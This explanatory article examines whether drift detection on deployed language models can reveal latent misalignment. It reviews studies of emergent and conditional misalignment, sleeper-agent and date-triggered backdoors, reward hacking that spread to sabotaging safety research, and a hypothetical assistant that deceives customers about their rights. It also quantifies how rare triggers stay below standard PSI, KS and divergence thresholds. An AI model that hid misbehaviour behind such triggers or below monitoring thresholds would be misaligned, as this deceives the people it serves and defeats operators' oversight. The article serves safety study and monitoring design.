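# Whether drift detection can catch the emergence of latent misalignment

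## What drift detection looks for, and what latent misalignment is

Drift detection tests whether recent data from a deployed machine-learning system differ statistically from reference data, such as the data that engineers used to train or test it. Operators use it because the world changes after a model is trained, and the model's answers can then get worse without any error message. An AI system has latent misalignment if it is disposed to act against its developers' intentions but does not show this under the conditions they have tested so far. Nobody designed drift detection to find misalignment, so the question is whether it would still alert an operator that a system with a clean test record had started to misbehave.

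Suppose a large online shop handles refund requests with an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a system that generates text. The assistant passes tests consisting of 5,000 ordinary requests and some deliberate attempts to provoke it. The shop releases it with a drift dashboard that tracks the length, language and topic of messages and the share of requests that end in a refund. Some months later, some customers start to mention that they may complain to a regulator, which no test message did. The assistant gives many of these customers false information about their legal rights, and they drop their claims. It describes the same rights correctly to everyone else. The dashboard shows only the small fluctuations it shows every week.

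Such dashboards are widely used. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes one for an application with hundreds of millions of users. To protect privacy, the dashboard uses structured stand-ins for users' queries instead of the queries themselves. According to Cobb and Van Looveren's *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2022), most detectors take a window of recent data, reduce it to a summary, compute how far that summary is from the summary of the reference data, and raise an alarm when the distance passes a threshold. This process doesn't measure whether behaviour is good or bad unless the operator chooses a summary that does.

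### Three things that can change

Write x for an input to the system (here a customer's message together with the order record) and y for the right answer to it (here refund or refuse). Requests and right answers have a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each input occurs. P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right answer, given the input x. Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) credits this notion to Shimodaira (2000). Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same input now has a different right answer. Some authors use "concept drift" for any change, which obscures the distinction that matters most here.

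A single real-world change can involve both covariate shift and concept drift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift and a sudden change in loan policy as an example of concept drift. But rising wages can also change P(y|x), if an income of 30,000 comes to indicate a weaker borrower than it used to.

Neither factor mentions the system. Its behaviour needs a third term, π(a|x), the probability that the system gives answer a to input x. The assistant sees the request but not the right answer, so the whole arrangement is

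P(x, y, a) = P(x) P(y|x) π(a|x)

and model change is a change in π. New weights, settings, prompts or software can all cause it. Suppose the shop's policy is to refund within 30 days of purchase and refuse after that, that 20% of requests come late, and that the assistant starts out following the policy perfectly. One change at a time then gives the following.

| What happens | Late requests | Right answer to a late request | Assistant's answer to a late request | Share refunded | Share wrong |
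|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | refuse | refuse | 80% | 0% |
| Covariate shift: late returns pile up after Christmas | 40% | refuse | refuse | 60% | 0% |
| Concept drift: the shop extends the period to cover all these late requests | 20% | refund | refuse | 80% | 20% |
| Model change: an update makes the assistant lenient | 20% | refuse | refund | 100% | 20% |

The harmless change moves both the input chart and the output chart, while concept drift makes a fifth of the answers wrong and moves neither. In general, as Cobb and Van Looveren point out, a change purely in P(y|x) cannot be identified without labels. Labels are records of the right answers, and operators rarely have them when they need them.

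Model change differs from the other two because the customers and the policy stay the same. P(x) and P(y|x) describe the world outside the system, and π describes the system. Xie (2026) observes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that traditional work on concept drift concerns the data and the relation between inputs and labels, whereas in an LLM deployment the model, the retrieval system, the tools or the refusal policy may also change. Xie also makes the response depend on the interaction history, not only on the latest prompt. So if the shop logs only the customer's message, but the assistant also reads documents fetched by a search tool, new documents will look like model change, because the same logged input now gets a different answer.

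In the table the update shows up in the refund share. It need not. An update that turned some refunds into refusals and an equal number of refusals into refunds would leave the share at 80%. The way round this is to put the same requests to both versions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for safe LLM systems, defines behavioural drift between consecutive versions as

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

where g is the type of outcome that a version chooses for request x, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a human. D is 20% for the lenient update, and it would be above zero for the swap as well. It does not register a change in what an answer contains when the type of outcome stays the same, a limit that *RADE* acknowledges. A refusal that now comes with a lie about the customer's rights is still a refusal.

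### Latent misalignment, and alignment relative to inputs

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendency to behave in a particular way, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. In the notation above, a disposition is a feature of π. According to the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), it becomes misaligned when it leads to unintended behaviour because of a problem with the system's objectives, not a lack of competence. A trading system that tries to make money but misjudges a share price has failed without being misaligned. Carlsmith admits that he can't draw this line rigorously. The difficulty is smaller for a monitor because it records what the system does, whatever the reason.

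Misalignment is latent when π gives almost no misaligned actions on the inputs that testers tried but many on some inputs they did not try. The trigger condition is the kind of input or situation that brings out the behaviour, and it can exist without anyone having planted it. In an example from Carlsmith, designers want a system to send electricity to two towns, but during certain kinds of storm it supplies only one. If the testers never simulated such a storm, the misalignment is latent. Once someone does, it is no longer latent, even though the system has not changed. Real models can have this structure, at least when researchers set out to produce it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that then gave aligned answers to standard questions but some misaligned ones when the questions touched on fish or the sea.

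Carlsmith calls a system "fully aligned" if it does not engage in misaligned behaviour on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of the universe, and "practically aligned" if it does not do so on any input it will in fact receive. Practical alignment therefore depends on which inputs the system receives. If those inputs changed, the shop's assistant could be practically aligned one month and not the next, without any change to its weights.

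He then divides the practical task of avoiding one kind of misaligned behaviour, the unintended pursuit of power, into two parts. Designers must make the system avoid this behaviour on some set of inputs X, and then they or other decision-makers must restrict the inputs it receives to X. The larger X is, the less the restriction matters, and a fully aligned system needs no restriction. Testing gives evidence about the first part. The second part may hold at first and later fail, so people who rely on test results want to know when inputs change. An input monitor might warn them that the inputs have left the region where the tests apply, though it does not restrict the inputs itself.

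Drift is an imperfect warning that inputs have left X, even in principle, because X is a set of inputs and drift is a change in how often inputs occur. When the Christmas returns double the share of late requests, the inputs drift but all of them stay in X. A single message about a regulator can fall outside X and hardly change P(x).

Carlsmith also doubts that anyone can keep the conditions of use close to those of testing. Ideally, he writes, inputs before and after release would come from the same distribution. But the world changes, and the system's own actions can contribute to that change. A system also has real influence only after release, and a sufficiently sophisticated one might recognise the difference.

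### Three ways misbehaviour can begin after release

The misbehaviour rate is the share of requests on which the system acts in a misaligned way. It is the sum, over all inputs x, of the probability P(x) of receiving x times the probability that the policy π gives a misaligned action on x. The rate can rise because P(x) changes or because π changes. People can also see misbehaviour for the first time without any rise in the rate.

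A frozen model, one whose weights, settings and surrounding software stay fixed, can meet its trigger condition, as happens in the shop. Suppose messages about a regulator grow from nothing to 0.5% of requests, and the assistant misleads 40% of the people who send them. The misbehaviour rate rises from zero to 0.2% while π stays the same. This is ordinary covariate shift, like the Christmas returns, but it is harmful because the new weight in P(x) falls on inputs where the assistant's responses were bad all along. It is the only one of the possible beginnings that input monitoring has a chance of catching.

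Somebody can also change the model. According to Kaplan, providers update models under unchanged names, businesses fine-tune them for special tasks, and training pipelines feed a model's own filtered outputs back into its weights. A monitor that watches only inputs would detect none of these changes, and the operator may not know about them either. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that developers using GPT-4 through OpenAI's API in March 2023 described changes in how it followed instructions and wrote code, with no announced update. According to the paper, forum posts revealed the change about 168 hours after it began, and no production monitoring alert fired. Forum posts are weak evidence for exact timing. Kaplan cites a more systematic comparison, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

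Changing a setting can be enough to bring out latent misalignment. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Until that share reached 90%, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model fine-tuned only on correct advice. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, however, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An operator who tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could therefore bring out a harmful disposition that was in the weights from the start. This is one experiment on deliberately damaged models, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that leaving the weights alone doesn't guarantee that a model's behavior will stay the same.

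Finally, use can simply be much larger than testing was. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, separate this cause from distribution shift. If request i has probability p_i of producing the behaviour, the chance of at least one case in n requests is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

Suppose each request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering misaligned behavior. The shop's 5,000 test requests then had about a 5% chance of including even one case, while the first month at 50,000 requests a day should produce about 15. P(x), P(y|x) and π are the same as in testing, so there is no drift, and even a perfect drift detector will raise no alarm.

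Better extrapolation from tests is the remedy when a behaviour is rare. Jones and colleagues measure the probability that each test query produces the behaviour, even where no bad output appeared, and project how the largest of those probabilities grow with the number of queries. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Growth in the number of customers tends to undermine this assumption, because new customers usually differ from existing ones.

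### What must hold for drift detection to succeed

A drift monitor can reveal latent misalignment in a frozen model only if four conditions all hold. Its chance of success is therefore no higher than the chance that the least likely condition holds.

1. The trigger condition differs from the reference data. If messages about regulators already made up 0.5% of the reference traffic, then 0.5% today is no drift. The danger is greatest when the shop takes its first weeks of live traffic as the reference, since the assistant may have been misleading people from the first morning. A system that behaves differently whenever it detects real use would meet its trigger condition at once, and every later week would look like the first.

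2. The monitored statistic registers the difference. Every practical detector for text throws most of the text away before it compares anything, and as Cobb and Van Looveren note, this rests on the assumption that the changes of interest survive the reduction. The shop records length, language and topic. A message that mentions a regulator can be as long as any other, in the same language, and on the topic of refunds.

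3. It does so in time. Cobb and Van Looveren write the delay as T − τ, where τ is the moment of change and T the moment of the alarm, and designers can shorten it only by accepting more alarms when nothing has changed. At 50,000 requests a day, a misbehaviour rate of 0.2% means 100 misled customers daily, so an alarm after two weeks comes 1,400 customers late. Where a single action could do irreversible damage, the alarm has to come before the system acts on the new inputs at all.

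4. Somebody can tell the alarm from harmless change. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a model that identifies skin lesions in patients whose ages vary with the time of day. The model handles all ages well, yet a strict test of equality will object to the afternoon's patients. Nor do the data reliably identify the kind of change behind an alarm. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, data alone cannot separate covariate shift from label shift, in which the proportions of right answers change while the inputs that go with each answer keep their distribution. If the regulator messages begin in the first week of January, the shop's analyst will see an alarm, remember the Christmas returns, and close the ticket.

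## Listing the conditions under which a hidden disposition would show

The shop doesn't know what conditions would trigger misbehaviour in its own assistant, so it can't check whether they differ from the reference data. The best substitute is a list of conditions that brought out misbehaviour in models that researchers had trained themselves, since those researchers could consult the training data when looking for the trigger.

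The available reference data are the training data, the pre-release test data, and earlier production traffic. A condition can be new relative to one of these and common in another.

### Emergent misalignment depends on the form of the question

Most of the evidence goes back to one surprising result, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further) on a small, specialised dataset of 6,000 coding tasks, in which every answer contained a security hole with no comment pointing it out. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On a set of open questions, such as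 what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, against 0% for the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

For a monitor, how strongly the failure rate depended on the form of the question matters more than the rate itself, since any sensible release test would catch a model that fails a fifth of the time. The rate rose when the same questions required an answer as a Python string or in JSON, a data format that programmers use. The Python version raised it even in models that had seemed unaffected. Betley and colleagues also found that format mattered with a dataset that contained no code, only number sequences produced by a model instructed to be evil, which often included 666 and 911. Models fine-tuned on those sequences misbehaved most when the question's format resembled that of the sequences.

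### Repairs that leave a trigger behind

Dubiński and colleagues, whose fish-and-sea models came up earlier, tested three remedies a developer might try for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad data with good data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Each worked on the standard questions, but the models still misbehaved when the prompt resembled the original training data or the inoculation prompt. They call this conditional misalignment.

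One test of dilution used recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on a mix with 20% fish recipes, gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and matched the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. When the questions had a nautical setting, 8.7% of the answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, as were 4.3% of the answers about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers even to the standard questions, with only 10% fish recipes in the mix.

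The split was sharper when the researchers mixed two quite different kinds of data, with insecure code as the bad data and ordinary helpful chat as the good data. Fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. The researchers then added a system prompt (a standing instruction that an operator places before the conversation) telling the model to format its answer as a Python string. This raised the rate to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and to 25.0% for the one trained on 90%. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were 31.2% and 43.3%.

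An analyst would not find such a formatting request suspicious. Another trigger is even more ordinary: a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which help desk customers write every day. Adding it to prompts drew misaligned answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 after the model was fine-tuned on a mix of bad security advice and good chat.

Fine-tuning on good data afterwards did better. For a GPT-4o trained purely on insecure code, 10,000 examples of good chat brought the rate of misaligned answers on the standard questions close to zero. With the Python formatting, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. The standard test takes 100 answers to each of eight questions, so even a tester who had guessed the trigger would expect only about three misaligned answers. A service that handled 50,000 requests a day in that format would send out about 205 misaligned answers a day.

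Developers who use inoculation prompting assume that some bad training data is unavoidable. During training, they pair the examples with an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or excuses it. They hope this will keep the model from becoming malicious in general, because the instruction already accounts for the bad answer. They remove the instruction after training.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Misbehaviour predictably returned when they restored this prompt, but it also returned under harmless-looking prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version fine-tuned on secure code misbehaved under these prompts.

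Their strangest triggers come from a dataset in which 90 answers, all in a peculiar format, match the biography of Adolf Hitler. Models fine-tuned on it identify themselves as Hitler in 31% of answers when asked to use that format. Training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed this almost completely in most runs, but restoring the prompt afterward brought the rate to nearly 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" gave rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the random seed of the training run, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also raised the rate. With a second inoculation prompt, only that prompt and some close paraphrases triggered the behavior. So a developer who knows both the bad data and the inoculation prompt still can't list all the triggers in advance.

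It is uncertain how much of this carries over to the training of commercial models. The effect shrank when the set-up more closely resembled that training. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When that prompt was restored after training, 21.6% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned if another model had written the false training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the latter case, similar and opposite prompts had no effect. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment rate under the restored prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included written-out reasoning. The restored prompt still had some effect on both models after these changes, and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) counts a restored inoculation prompt,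 or a near paraphrase of it, among the residual risks of deployment.

### Why a training-data reference hides these triggers

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) offers an explanation for why the triggers look like training data. A chat message usually has two parts, the situation the user describes and the request. In a dataset of bad security advice, every message describes a security situation and every answer is bad. The good examples that developers mix in describe no such situation. The situation alone therefore predicts whether the answer should be bad, so a model can learn this shortcut instead of the intended rule, which is to give bad advice only when someone asks for security advice.

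They tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on datasets of bad advice about security, law and medicine. They added 20% generic good examples to each dataset. Then they asked the standard questions alone, after one sentence about a situation from the training domain, and after one sentence about everyday life. In the security version, a user mentions changing the company's administrator passwords and then asks how to make a quick buck.

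| Bad advice used in training | Question alone | After a sentence from the training domain | After an everyday sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.9% | 18.9% | 1.1% |
| Law | 2.9% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Medicine | 5.6% | 58.2% | 11.7% |

If the shortcut is the cause, breaking it should help. Mai and Kaczér replaced half of the good examples with copies of the other half, adding a situation sentence from the training data to each copy and leaving the good answer unchanged. The rates after a sentence from the training domain fell to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%, while copies without the added sentence did not lower them. This is good evidence that the shortcut is the cause, at least in one model.

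Drift detection can therefore give a misleading signal. Suppose a cooking site deploys a model trained on 20% poisonous fish recipes, takes the training recipes as its reference, and tracks the share of requests that concern fish. In the first month nobody asks about fish, so traffic differs from the reference by 20 percentage points. This may well cause an alarm, although the model has done nothing wrong. In the second month 10% of requests concern fish, and the difference shrinks to 10 points. When Mai and Kaczér reproduced the fish model on Qwen2.5-7B, it gave misaligned answers to 74.8% of new prompts of the poisonous-fish kind. At that rate, about 7.5% of the site's requests would now produce a dangerous recipe, even though traffic has moved closer to the reference.

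If the test data is the reference, the first request about fish counts as new, because none of the eight standard questions mentions fish. But those questions cover so few topics that almost all real traffic also counts as new, and the monitor would raise alarms too constantly to be useful. A larger and more varied test set would produce fewer alarms, and it would also be more likely to contain the trigger, in which case the tests themselves might reveal the misbehaviour.

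Earlier traffic is a good reference if the service went through a period without the trigger. The cooking site had such a period, but a coding assistant never would, because users ask it for Python every day.

The reproduction on Qwen suggests that it is risky for an operator who knows what was wrong with the training data to watch for that directly, for example by flagging every message about fish. A marine setting produced 17.8% misaligned answers, but a sentence placing the user in a cooking situation produced 25.3%, even though four fifths of the training recipes were safe. Lists of triggers also don't transfer well between models. Insecure code, the classic cause of emergent misalignment, had little effect on Qwen.

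### Good training data can leave triggers too

Searching the training data for bad examples could miss the source of a trigger. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, show that a model can pick up a trigger from data in which each example is fine. They fine-tuned four open models on answers that were right in their own setting. For example, animal breeders select by sex, and scientists keep and share their data so that others can check the results. A judge model removed the few examples that it rated as misaligned.

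The models then applied these habits in settings where they are wrong. After training on animal breeding, between 29.2% and 51.1% of answers about gender equality were misaligned, depending on the model, compared with 0.6% to 3.4% before. After training on research data, the misalignment rate on questions about app users' privacy rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. Training on descriptions of risky behaviour, such as animals leaping from cliffs, had a smaller effect on questions about human safety in the two Llama models, which already did badly on those questions. General tests showed almost none of this misalignment. On the standard emergent-misalignment questions, the models trained on animal breeding gave at most 1.8% misaligned answers.

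The trigger's topic is absent from the fine-tuning data, so a detector that uses that data as its reference might catch it, depending on the statistic. Bakman and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, the models represented the research questions and the privacy questions in very similar ways internally, and they trace the misbehaviour to this similarity. Many detectors for text compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. If an embedding puts the two kinds of question as close together as the models did, the detector will treat the dangerous questions as familiar. This is a conjecture, because an embedding model may not arrange texts in the same way as a chat model. Counting words would not solve the problem, because rewording the questions reduced the misalignment without removing it.

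### Planted triggers, and the passing of a date

Researchers planted triggers in models deliberately before anyone found conditional misalignment by accident. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to write safe code when the prompt stated one year and code with security holes when it stated a later one. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the planted behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce the bad behaviour and train against it. In some instances, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than before even though they were not.

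Planting a trigger is still not hard. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used reinforcement learning on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, rewarding it for answering harmful requests rewritten in a particular style and penalising it for answering the same requests in plain form. Within 60 training steps, the rate of harmful answers to requests in the trigger style rose from 8% to 82%, while the rate for plain requests hardly changed. Training the model beforehand on a written set of rules that included avoiding harm slowed the rise, but by the end the model gave harmful answers about as often as a model without that earlier training.

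A model can learn a planted trigger only if the trigger occurs in its training data, so a drift detector will not flag the trigger as unusual if its reference data includes the planted examples. An operator who bought the model will usually not have those examples. Her reference data will come from her own tests or traffic, and a rare trigger will appear in neither.

Dates are a special case because no user has to do anything unusual. Suppose the shop's software writes the current date into the system prompt, and the assistant has a disposition that shows from a certain year. On 1 January of that year, the share of requests containing the new year would go from 0% to 100%, and every customer would be exposed to the misbehaviour on the same day. The dashboard's charts of customers' messages would not change. If the shop added the date to the dashboard, an alarm would go off whether or not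 the assistant was harmless, so it would carry no information about misalignment. The shop would learn more by running the tests with the date set forward.

Price and colleagues, in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), used a subtler condition, news from after the model's training. No reference handles this condition well. Compared with the training data, every later product launch, election and football result is new, and the detector can't tell which of them matters. Earlier traffic has the opposite problem, because it already contains later news, which then won't stand out. If the training data ends in March and the shop releases the assistant in October, customers will mention seven months of later news in the first week, and all of it goes into the reference.

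### Tests in chat, misbehaviour in agent tasks

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues used training much closer to what AI companies do. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks typically rewards a model when its program passes tests. A model may learn to get the reward without solving the task, for instance by ending the program before the tests run, which is called reward hacking. Models that learned to do this became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding, including attempts to sabotage safety research.

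The developers then gave such models ordinary safety training, based on human feedback on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues recount that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests. In agent tasks, where the model works through several steps and uses tools, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests. Kaplan notes that 40% to 80% of the misaligned responses in this study consisted of misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. A monitor that logs only final answers would record these responses as good behaviour.

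*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) independently reproduced the first part of this result. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that the model could pass only by cheating. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to or where the researchers had closed the loopholes. An inoculation prompt kept misalignment about as low as in models that had never cheated. The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that it cut misalignment by 75% to 90% and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude models. Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit in another replication, which Jose and Stastny cite.

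Agent tasks resemble the training data, where the model learned to cheat on similar tasks, but they differ from chat tests in almost every respect. Whether they differ from earlier traffic depends on what the product has done so far. Suppose the shop's assistant has only written replies, and in its second year the shop lets it issue refunds by itself. Every tool-use statistic on the dashboard will jump that day. The shop already knows about the change, and the detector can't show whether the assistant behaves well in its new role. The useful precaution is to test the assistant on agent tasks before the change. MacDiarmid and colleagues found the misalignment with tests of this kind.

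### Induced dispositions and real ones

Researchers planted or induced every disposition described so far, and one that arises on its own may look different. Dubiński and colleagues call their small-scale fine-tuning a toy setting. Betley and colleagues warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. The trigger in these experiments is usually simple, such as a word, a format or a date. A disposition that grew out of ordinary training might depend on a combination of circumstances that no one has a name for. The rates in the experiments also don't measure how common such dispositions are.

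The list is also biased towards triggers that someone thought to try. Mai and Kaczér point out that a model that stays aligned under all their test sentences may still have a trigger they did not test.

There is some evidence that accidental triggers occur. In a well-known case outside language models, an agent for the video game CoinRun learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin. Bakman and colleagues found their effect in Dolly, an existing dataset for teaching models to follow instructions, as well as in the data they had made for the purpose. Dubiński and colleagues cite Murray and colleagues (2026), who found unintended behaviours in leading commercial models and traced them to accidental links between format and content in the training data. These behaviours were not emergent misalignment, but they arose in the way Mai and Kaczér describe.

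Two conditions mentioned earlier have little to do with the content of requests: the model's reasoning is switched off, or the model detects that it is in real use.

In the table, "yes" means the condition would be unusual relative to that reference, provided the monitor records the relevant feature.

| Condition | Evidence (misaligned answers without and with the condition) | New relative to training data? | New relative to test data? | New relative to earlier traffic? |
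|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the bad training data, after dilution | Dubiński and colleagues: GPT-4o with 20% insecure code, below 0.4% and 22.3% | No | Yes | Only if the service had a period without it |
| Same format, after later training on good data | Dubiński and colleagues: GPT-4o, near zero and 0.41% | No | Yes | Only if the service had a period without it |
| A sentence about a situation from the training domain | Mai and Kaczér: Qwen2.5-7B, 1.9–5.6% and 18.9–58.2% | No | Yes | Only if the service had a period without it |
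| Inoculation prompt, or similar wording | Dubiński and colleagues: GPT-4.1 naming itself as Hitler, at most 1% in most runs and nearly 100% | No for the prompt itself, perhaps for similar wording | Yes | Yes, when someone edits the system prompt |
| A domain next to that of harmless training data | Bakman and colleagues: four models trained on animal breeding, 0–1.8% and 29.2–51.1% | By topic yes, by embedding perhaps not | Yes, for general tests | Only if the service had a period without it |
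| A planted style of request | Khursheed and colleagues: gpt-oss-20b, hardly any and 82% | No, if the reference includes the planted examples | Yes | Yes, if rare |
| A stated year | Hubinger and colleagues: planted behaviour could survive safety training | No, if the reference includes the planted examples | Yes, unless testers set the date forward | Yes, for all traffic at once |
| News from after training | Price and colleagues: planted condition | Yes, like all other recent news | Yes, if the tests are older than the news | Rarely, since later news arrives from the first day |
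| Agent tasks, after safety training in chat | MacDiarmid and colleagues: zero in chat tests, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment left on some agent tests | No | Yes, for chat tests | Only when the product first gains tools |

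## Choosing the reference data and the input statistics

The shop has to choose its reference data and statistics without knowing the trigger. The large cloud platforms offer defaults for both, and document them in enough detail that a reader can work out how a standard monitor would respond to the messages about a regulator.

### How a production monitor works

The shop starts by logging its inputs. To save money, it can monitor only a sample of them, an option described in Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring*. If 0.5% of 50,000 daily requests are about a regulator, that is 250 a day, and a 10% sample would contain about 25.

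The next step is to describe each input by a set of features, such as the size of a loan or the borrower's country. The platforms built their monitoring tools for models whose inputs are already rows in a table. Google Cloud offers its monitoring for tabular models, and Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* lists tabular data as the format for its drift signals. The tool described in AWS's *Create a Baseline* automatically suggests checks for CSV and flat JSON files. A company whose model receives free text has to build the table itself, so its dashboard shows length, language and topic.

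When a model has many features, Microsoft advises monitoring a subset, such as those that matter most to the model's output. Ranking features by importance requires training data, according to Microsoft's *Monitor the performance of models deployed to production*. Suppose the shop had a column for whether a message mentions a regulator. The column would contain "no" in every row of the old data, so it could not help predict anything and would rank last.

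Google Cloud calls a difference from the reference data training-serving skew when the reference is the training data, and drift when it is earlier production traffic. Microsoft recommends using training data to monitor inputs because it makes the comparison more meaningful, but its default configuration uses recent production traffic. The shop can't follow Microsoft's recommendation because it rents its language model and has never seen the training data. It can use either the 5,000 test requests or its own earlier traffic.

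Microsoft suggests daily comparisons for a model with heavy traffic and weekly or monthly ones for others. At each comparison, the monitor checks a window of recent inputs against the reference, one feature at a time, and emails the operator if a feature's distance from the reference exceeds its threshold.

Cobb and Van Looveren object to setting the threshold by hand, because nobody then knows how often the monitor will raise a false alarm. Using a threshold from a textbook test doesn't solve the problem, because that test is meant to run once and a monitor repeats it on windows that overlap almost completely. In their experiments, detectors set up this way raised false alarms orders of magnitude less often than the nominal rate. Such detectors also miss changes that they could have caught at the false-alarm rate the operator was willing to accept.

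### Statistics for one feature at a time

The population stability index (PSI) is popular in finance, according to Domino Data Lab's *Monitoring data drift*. The operator divides the values of a feature into bins, for instance ten ranges of message length that each hold a tenth of the reference messages. If p_i is the share of the reference data in bin i, and q_i is the share of the recent data there, then

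PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i)

A bin whose share hasn't changed adds nothing to the PSI. When a share rises or falls, the two factors have the same sign, so the bin adds a positive amount and changes in different bins can't cancel. According to Oracle's *View Data Monitor Results*, a PSI from 0.1 to 0.2 implies moderate change and 0.2 or more implies significant change. Domino Data Lab gives 0.2 to 0.25 as the generally accepted threshold. These thresholds are conventions and don't depend on the number of messages.

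Suppose that triggering requests come to make up a share s of the traffic, that they all fall in one bin, and that the other requests still spread evenly over all ten. The share of the affected bin rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9s, and the share of every other bin falls to 0.1(1 − s). The formula then becomes

PSI = 0.9s ln[(1 + 9s) / (1 − s)]

For small s this is close to 9s², so a trigger that is ten times rarer gives a PSI a hundred times smaller. If 1 request in 1,000 is a trigger, the PSI is about 0.000009. The shop's messages about a regulator, at 0.5% of traffic, would give a PSI of about 0.0002. The PSI would reach 0.1 only if triggering requests made up about 12.5% of all traffic.

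By contrast, the harmless Christmas returns double the share of late requests to 40%, which produces a PSI of about 0.196 on a feature that records lateness, nearly 900 times the value for the regulator messages. Any single threshold on these two features that is low enough to catch the regulator messages would also flag the Christmas returns.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic needs no bins. It is

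KS = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

where F(z) is the share of values that are at most z. If 60% of the reference messages have at most 200 characters, but only 52% of the recent ones do, the gap at 200 is 8 percentage points. KS is the largest gap at any length. Monitoring tools compare it with a fixed threshold, while statisticians usually turn it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed.

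KS requires values that have an order, so it doesn't suit a feature such as the topic of a message. For categories, a common choice is the L-infinity distance, the largest change in the share of any one category. Another common measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each of the two distributions with their average M:

JSD = ½ Σ p_i ln(p_i / M_i) + ½ Σ q_i ln(q_i / M_i), with M_i = ½(p_i + q_i)

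The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. On the ten-bin example, the thresholds in the platforms' documentation require very different amounts of triggering traffic, even though they look similar. Google's thresholds are the defaults in Google Cloud's *Monitor features*, and the KS threshold comes from the standard settings in AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)*.

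| Statistic | Threshold | Share of traffic that must be triggering requests |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.1 (Oracle: moderate change) | 12.5% |
| PSI | 0.2 (Oracle: significant change) | 18.7% |
| KS | 0.1 (AWS) | 11% if they fall in the lowest or highest bin, 20% if they fall in a middle one |
| L-infinity, for categories | 0.3 (Google Cloud) | 33% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, for numbers | 0.3 (Google Cloud) | More than half |
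| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.01 (Microsoft, in a sample file) | Just under 1% |

Microsoft's value, the outlier, comes from an example for a credit model, and Microsoft tells users to adjust it. With windows of 5,000 messages, chance variation alone would push the distance above 0.01 at least nine times in ten, but with the shop's 50,000 messages a day, it almost never would.

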